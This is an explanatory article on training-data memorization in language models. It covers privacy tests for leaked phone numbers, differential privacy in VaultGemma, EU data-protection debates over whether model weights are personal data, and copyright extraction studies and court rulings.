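Developers of newer models usually report results from the standard 50-token test. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Google observed no personal information in the outputs that counted as memorized, for any Gemma 3 model. This is reassuring about long copied passages but much weaker evidence about phone numbers, because the test can miss numbers the model memorized and flag numbers it didn't.

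Google's test counts an output as approximately memorized if its edit distance from the training text is at most 10 percent, which is five tokens out of 50. Google's tokenizer for VaultGemma, a model in the same family, makes every digit a separate token, so an output could have five wrong digits in a ten-digit phone number and still meet that threshold.

The opposite error is more serious for privacy. Suppose a 50-token suffix starts with a phone number, and the model gives the whole number a probability of 0.9. The other 40 tokens are ordinary prose with a probability of 0.7 each. The exact suffix then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7⁴⁰, or about 0.0000006, which is far below the threshold of 0.001, yet nine out of ten queries return the correct number. Greedy decoding would also fail the test if a single later word differed, and nobody would then check that output for personal information.

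A better test would check whether the phone number's digits appear anywhere in the output, ignoring spaces and punctuation. Its controls should be phone numbers from outside the training data, in similar contexts.

### Removing duplicates and filtering outputs

Maricato compared Pythia's 2.8-billion-weight model with a version trained on deduplicated data and found no significant difference in leak rates, which were 12.8 percent for the standard model and 14.0 percent for the deduplicated one. The repetition table suggests that removing duplicates should lower the probability of a leak, but with 500 documents, the test could have missed a reduction of a few percentage points. The deduplicated model also went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times, which put some of the repetition back.

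The type of duplicate probably matters too. The developers had removed whole documents that were nearly identical. A phone number in an email signature can occur in hundreds of different messages, and this procedure keeps them all. To protect the number, a developer would have to find and remove the repeated number itself.

Output filters work on a finished model. Ippolito and colleagues showed that a filter that blocks exact copies still lets altered copies through. For the *Gatsby* passage, LLaMA 1 13B produces an exact copy with probability 0.143, and an exact copy or near-copy with probability at least 0.716. If a filter rejects the exact copy and samples again, the exact extraction probability falls to zero, but at least 67 percent of the outputs that pass are near-copies.

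Filters can work better for phone numbers and email addresses, because a number with one wrong digit is a different number. Maricato considers a filter based on a list of sensitive strings more reliable than changing the temperature or using nucleus sampling, which barely affected the leaks. Such a filter would have to ignore formatting, so that it still caught a phone number written with dots instead of hyphens. It would also need a complete list of the details to protect, and it offers no protection once someone has downloaded the weights.

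### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can change the finished model. During training, the software caps each record's influence on the weights and adds random noise. Melis and colleagues give the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

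Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The limit also covers anything produced from the model, including its answer to a prompt. The probability that a query returns a given phone number therefore obeys the same inequality:

p(trained with the record) ≤ e^ε × p(trained without it) + δ

Both probabilities are averages over the randomness in training. This is an upper bound that holds for every prompt, whereas the beam-search sum is a lower bound.

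In *VaultGemma* (2025), Google describes a model with 1 billion weights that it trained this way from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, training on one record can raise the probability of an output to at most about 7.4 times what it would otherwise be, plus δ. If a model trained without the record would produce a phone number once in 10 billion queries, training on it raises that to at most 8.5 in 10 billion. A passage can reach the 0.001 threshold only if its probability without the record would have been at least 0.000135.

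The formal guarantee weakens quickly for repeated details, which are also the ones that leak most. It protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count separately. With k copies of a record, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), and the δ term also grows. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. Seven copies give a factor of e¹⁴, or 1.2 million, and raise the maximum probability for the same phone number to about 1 in 7,000. With 12 copies, the formula gives a maximum above 1, so it no longer limits the probability. These are worst cases, and the real probability may be far lower.

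Google tested the model on about a million training samples with the 50-token test and detected no exact or approximate copies. Every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, had produced some. If the samples were independent, the rate of detectable copies is below about three in a million with 95 percent confidence. The test can still miss phone numbers, but for this model the mathematical limit covers details that occur only once.

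Attacks can test the guarantee because their success rates put a lower bound on ε. If an attack recognizes 10 percent of the training records and wrongly flags 1 percent of other records, ε must be at least ln(0.10/0.01), or about 2.3. Such a result for VaultGemma would show an error in its training or its privacy calculation.

VaultGemma's privacy protection greatly reduces its ability. VaultGemma scored 11.2 percent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8 percent. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual accuracy on science topics of 39.5 percent for VaultGemma and 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B.

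### Whether the model itself is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights meet this definition, anyone who shares or downloads the model needs a legal basis for doing so. People could also ask for access to their data in the model, or ask to have that data deleted.

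The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark argued that language models do not contain personal data because training turns the text into abstract probability weights. The Danish authority compared the result to a statistical report. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) disagree in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, arguing that the GDPR covers data in any format, including a compressed image that no one can read directly. They add that a language model, unlike a statistical report, can return someone's details when a user types in a name.

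They also edited GPT-J to give the US president's surname as "Macron" instead of "Trump", as evidence that models store such facts. The edited model still answered "Trump" when they rephrased the question. The experiment only weakly supports their case, because a president's name appears in a great many documents and so doesn't show how models handle information about private individuals. Their stronger argument is that storing someone's phone number as weights makes little difference once the model returns it on request.

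The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models trained on personal data are not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each one separately. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting the data of any person in the training set, expressly including by probabilistic means, must be insignificant. So must the likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, so they may judge a public model more strictly than one that only a company's employees can access.

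Nolte and colleagues read the opinion as implying that most such models are personal data, which is more than the board said. But the standard is hard to meet. It applies to every person, so a low average extraction rate is not enough. Because the estimates are lower bounds, a high one for a single person's record can show that a model fails, but they can't show that a model passes. Pythia would probably fail, since its training data is public and anyone could easily run 32 queries.

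In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same dataset can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another, according to *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* by Joshi, Brookes and Young. The case did not involve an AI model, but by the same logic, a model could be personal data for a company that has the weights and the training text, and anonymous for a customer who can only send it a few queries.

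The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus package would change the GDPR's definition to match the ruling. According to the National Law Review, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor were clearly uneasy about this change in February 2026. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) still treated the package as a proposal in November.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published for consultation in July, contain a test that resembles differential privacy. An assessor can check whether a conclusion about someone comes from that person's data by comparing the results with and without their records. If the conclusion follows equally well either way, it comes from general knowledge and does not count against the data's anonymity. If the test were applied to a language model, an address that the model correctly guessed from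 a name and a company's usual pattern would not count against anonymity, even though a stranger would then have the person's real address.

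## What the estimates show about copyright

Copyright cases also raise the question of whether a model's weights contain the text they can reproduce, but these cases concern particular works rather than particular people. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues identify three questions in the US lawsuits over language models: whether training on copyrighted text is fair use (use the law allows without the owner's permission), whether the model itself is a copy of works it memorized, and whether its outputs are copies. Extraction estimates are evidence on the second and third questions, but they do not help decide whether the training was lawful.

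### Testing 200 books on 14 models

The 2025 study by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues now covers 200 books from Books3 and 14 models with public weights. The researchers drew 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. Ten of the models, Pythia 12B and nine Llama models, were trained on Books3. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google have not disclosed whether their three models were trained on it. Microsoft says it did not train the remaining model, Phi 4, on whole copyrighted books.

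For each book and model, the researchers calculated the exact extraction probability of overlapping passages starting every ten characters, with the usual settings and threshold. They then mapped the book as a strip from its first character to its last. About 20 suffixes include each character, and the character's color shows the highest probability among them. White areas contain nothing extractable.

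The map for Llama 3.1 70B and George Orwell's *1984* is colored throughout the novel, and the main gaps are an editor's foreword and an appendix. Suffixes with a probability of at least 0.25 cover 54 percent of the file. Maps of other books have only a few colored spots. In Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the seven largest models in the Llama, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google groups all memorized the same two areas, which contain famous quotations that many websites repeat.

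The table gives coverage, the share of a book's text in extractable suffixes.

| Book | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.41% | 2.62% | 36.41% | 96.27% | 58.21% | 1.73% |
| *1984* | 1.88% | 16.21% | 71.21% | 81.19% | 30.59% | 5.09% |
| *The Alchemist* | 0.66% | 2.92% | 10.75% | 49.06% | 5.84% | 1.04% |
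| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 0.89% | 1.51% | 7.92% | 14.26% | 4.40% | 0.74% |
| *Beloved* | 0.09% | 0.45% | 3.58% | 12.54% | 1.55% | 0.32% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.36% | 0.29% | 0.32% | 0.43% | 0.38% | 0.25% |

Most models memorized little of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, coverage is below 2 percent for 126 of the 200 books. It is between 2 and 10 percent for 33 books, between 10 and 50 percent for 26, and above 50 percent for 15. Nine of those 15 are still in copyright in the United States, including four *Harry Potter* novels, *1984* and *The Hobbit*. These counts can't be scaled up to all of Books3, because the researchers picked many of the books for their popularity. But the half they picked at random included *The Alchemist*, which has coverage of 49 percent.

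Models trained on the same book can memorize very different amounts of it. Pythia 12B was trained on the same collection as the Llama models, and its highest coverage for any book is 4.12 percent. Among Meta's largest models, which are similar in size, coverage of the first *Harry Potter* book rose from 35 percent for LLaMA 1 to 36 percent for Llama 2, 94 percent for Llama 3 and 96 percent for Llama 3.1. Something about how Meta trained the later models probably caused the jump, but the study does not identify it.

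When a model can reproduce only a very small percentage of a book, that text is often not the author's own. Phi 4 could reproduce four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including one from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The Llama models also gave these passages high probabilities. The 0.43 percent coverage of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* could be mostly the copyright notice and similar standard text.

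Coverage also depends on how much of the book the tester supplies. With prefixes of 800 tokens instead of 50, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rises from 12.5 to nearly 80 percent. However, a stretch of roughly 45,000 characters in *We Were Eight Years in Power* remained mostly unextractable at every prefix length tested.

### Why an average says little about one book

On randomly chosen passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B has an extraction rate of about 0.6 percent. A model that had memorized one book in 200 completely and nothing from the others would have a similar rate, 0.5 percent. One author would then have strong evidence of copying and the other 199 would have none, so the average would not describe the evidence any one author has. Defendants still cite low averages to argue that memorization is a rare bug, and plaintiffs cite studies that extracted text by other people.

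Coverage can differ widely even between books by the same author. For Llama 3.1 70B, it is 14.26 percent for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 0.91 percent for his novel *The Water Dancer* and zero for his memoir *The Beautiful Struggle*.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues conclude that class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorization, because US courts generally require class members to share common questions and the same kind of injury. Mark Lemley, a law professor who co-led the legal analysis, has represented AI companies in copyright cases, but the measurements support this conclusion. The conclusion does not extend to claims that a developer downloaded pirated books, since those claims do not depend on what the model memorized. Individual testing is also practical, as the study's roughly 3,000 experiments averaged about three hours each on one graphics processor.

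All these figures count only exact copies, so they probably understate how much recognizable text a model can reproduce. The 2026 beam-search study measured how large the understatement was, but it used books that are in the public domain in the United States, so nobody can sue over them there. The size also varied too much between books and models to be used to correct the figure for a disputed novel. A plaintiff would need to run the search on their own book. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later ran it on *The Da Vinci Code*.

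### The expert tests in Kadrey v. Meta

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors including Kadrey, Coates and Sarah Silverman sued Meta for training Llama on their books. They argued, among other things, that Llama could reproduce parts of the books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025. He rejected this argument, relying on expert tests in which Llama produced no more than about 50 words from any of the books, even with prompts designed to draw out training text.

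Those tests measured how much continuous text a model produced, whereas the probability estimates measure how likely it is to produce one short passage when given the text just before it. A 50-token suffix is about 37 words, so a model could reproduce every suffix in a book, one at a time, without any single output exceeding 50 words.

Suppose each 50-token passage in a chapter has a probability of 0.1. Every passage is far above the threshold, so coverage of the chapter is 100 percent. But if the probability stays at 0.1 as the model continues, only one output in 100 contains two consecutive passages, which total about 75 words. An expert who ran a prompt ten times would have about a 90 percent chance of never seeing both passages in the same output. Teacher forcing would give the probability in a single pass.

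For most of the authors, the two methods lead to the same conclusion. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage is 0.43 percent for *Sandman Slim* and 0.63 percent for Silverman's *The Bedwetter*. *We Were Eight Years in Power* is the main exception, and its map includes long, unbroken stretches of extractable text. An expert who started prompts inside those stretches and sampled many times might have obtained more than 50 words, depending on the version of Llama and its settings.

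The judge was considering whether Llama's outputs could harm the market for the books. The length of continuous text is the better measure for that, because scattered 37-word passages can't substitute for a book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also think it unlikely that people could extract enough of most works to replace them. But short outputs are weak evidence about what the weights contain.

### Rulings in Munich and London

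The Munich Regional Court has twice held that memorization in a model is copying. In November 2025, it ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had returned the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts, and the court concluded that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics. It held OpenAI, not the users who entered the prompts, responsible for the outputs.

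GEMA won another case on July 31, 2026, against Suno, a US company whose model generates music. n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) names "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young" among the songs in dispute. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), which cites a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, the court found four kinds of infringement: copying the songs for training in the United States, memorizing them in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and producing the outputs.

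The Munich judges compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file. Both formats use lossy compression, which discards some detail but keeps enough to reproduce a recognizable picture or recording. By that reasoning, a model can contain a copy even if it outputs the work with small changes, so near-copies would be relevant evidence as well as exact ones.

The English High Court reached a different result on November 4, 2025, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty dropped its claims about training and outputs after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK. The remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported or dealt in. According to a legal comment on Mondaq, the court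 found that the model cannot be an infringing copy because it does not retain copies of its training images.

The Suno ruling conflicts with this decision only in part, because the courts considered different claims, although The Freelance calls it a direct contradiction. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures. The High Court therefore did not have to rule on a model that demonstrably returns a particular work.

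In December 2025, Getty received permission to appeal. It argues that a model can be an "infringing copy" without containing an actual copy. Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge who granted permission said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Getty was due to present its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

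Rights holders in England may not need to prove memorization if Getty wins. Otherwise, they will have to show that a model stores their work, and extraction estimates would be an obvious way to do so.

The EU's highest court may have to rule on models' outputs before it considers their weights. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model's responses infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. If the court agreed, developers would have a reason to block copied news articles, but the ruling would not decide whether the weights contain copies.

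### Whether memorized text in the weights is a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of the works it has memorized, at least under US law. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a physical object in which a work is fixed by any method, and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with the help of a machine. If a model returns a long and distinctive passage that was not in the prompt, they reason, the passage must be encoded in its weights: "There is nowhere else it could be." The weights count as a copy even though nobody can read them directly, just as an MP3 file does even though nobody can hear it without software.

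Developers often reply that a model contains only statistical correlations. This is a weak answer, because an MP3 file also contains only numbers.

A better reply is that a model returns a memorized passage only after a suitable prompt, and then only with some probability, whereas an MP3 player returns the same recording to anyone who presses play. When a user samples from the full distribution, every text has some probability, including novels that nobody has written yet. If any chance of reproducing a work made a model a copy of it, every model would be a copy of every book. The law would therefore need a minimum probability, and the Copyright Act does not provide one. The prompt also supplies some of the information, since the model in these tests receives 50 tokens of the book and has to produce the next 50.

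Comparing memorized passages with unseen ones answers much of this objection. If the model gives a passage probability p after the preceding text, someone who has the model and that text can identify the passage with about −log₂ p more bits of information, each the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| Passage of 50 tokens | Probability | Extra bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly memorized | 0.5 | 1 |
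| At the extraction threshold | 0.001 | 10 |
| Most predictable passage in an unseen novel | below 10⁻¹⁵ | at least 50 |
| Stored as plain text, without a model | – | about 1,600 |

The unseen novel is *Great Big Beautiful Life*, which came out in 2025, after Meta trained Llama 3.1. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested about 62,000 passages from it. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, even when the model received 800 tokens of context.

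A model's general knowledge of English therefore makes any passage easier to identify, but every passage in this unseen novel still needed at least 50 bits. A passage that needs only 10 bits is at least a trillion times more probable than any of those. Most of that difference must come from training on the passage or on copies of it. The prefix can't explain it, because the model received a prefix in both cases.

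The reply is convincing for *Sandman Slim*, where almost nothing is extractable, but it fails for Llama 3.1 70B and the first *Harry Potter* book, which the model could rebuild almost word for word from its opening line. *Beloved* is harder to judge because most of the novel is extractable if the tester supplies 800 tokens at a time, but only an eighth is with 50 tokens. Whether the reply holds there depends on how much prompting a court would allow.

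### What a probability of one in a thousand means

Courts have not adopted the researchers' threshold of 0.001, and its legal meaning differs between outputs and weights.

Developers have a strong answer to copyright claims about outputs. If a 37-word suffix has a probability of 0.001, a user would have to enter the preceding 50 tokens about 1,000 times on average to get it, and couldn't tell which output was the real text. To recover half of a book this way, the user would already need the other half. Longer copies would be much rarer. A page of about 300 words contains eight consecutive suffixes, so the chance of getting the whole page would be 10⁻²⁴ if each had a probability of 0.001 given the text before it, and 43 percent if each had a probability of 0.9.

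Developers can also argue that a person who runs thousands of prompts to obtain one copy is misusing the model. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues agree that such a user should probably bear some of the responsibility. They think the case against the developer is stronger when simple prompts are enough, as in the OpenAI case in Munich.

Rights holders can answer that popular models have millions of users, so even a passage that a model rarely reproduces may reach many people. Anyone with the weights can also use beam search, which returns some of these passages on the first attempt.

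The developers' answer is much stronger for an ordinary passage in a novel than for song lyrics, because few people will ever type the same 50 tokens from the novel, while many people ask for a song by its title. A useful test of outputs would start from prompts that people actually enter and measure how often the model produces a substantial copy.

The argument favors rights holders more when it concerns the model's weights. If a passage is encoded in the weights, they contain a copy of it whether the model outputs it once in two queries or once in 1,000. On this view, the threshold of 0.001 is stricter than it needs to be, and passages with much lower probabilities could also count.

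Developers can argue that 37 words are too few to matter. Under US law, a derivative work must be substantially similar to the original, and a few short passages may not be enough, particularly if some are quotations from other writers. The number of such passages therefore matters more than the probability of any one of them. Coverage, with boilerplate and quotations removed, is better evidence of how much of a work a model contains.

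### What follows if a model is a copy

Even if a court finds that a model contains a copy, the copy might still be fair use. US courts have so far been unreceptive to the argument that models are derivative works of the books they were trained on. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues think a developer has a strong fair-use defense if the model memorizes text but produces only new, noninfringing outputs. The defense is less straightforward if the developer publishes or sells the weights, because doing so also distributes the copy.

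Cooper, Lemley and colleagues contrast memorized books with *Authors Guild v. Google*, the 2015 case in which a US appeals court allowed Google to scan books for a searchable database. The court rejected the argument that hackers might break in and take the full texts. If a model has memorized a book, someone who has the model's weights can recover text from the book without breaking into anything, but the researchers expect people who want a pirated novel to keep using easier methods.

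Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from Hugging Face 105,029 times in May 2025. If the weights contain *Harry Potter*, each download could count as distributing a copy. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues warn that the resulting damages, or orders to destroy the models, could threaten the survival of AI companies if the models have memorized enough books.

The damages depend heavily on the number of works infringed. US law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, without proof of actual losses and regardless of how many copies people download. For the nine in-copyright books in the study with coverage above 50 percent, the maximum would be $1.35 million, which Meta could easily pay. For 10,000 books, it would be $1.5 billion. Actual damages could be higher, and an order to stop distributing a model could cost far more than either.

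Such an order would also be hard to enforce against people who already have the weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could filter the outputs or replace the model, even if the model had memorized the same books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones. But they doubt that lawmakers should protect every open model, because developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates, and some may have deliberately trained on particular books many times.
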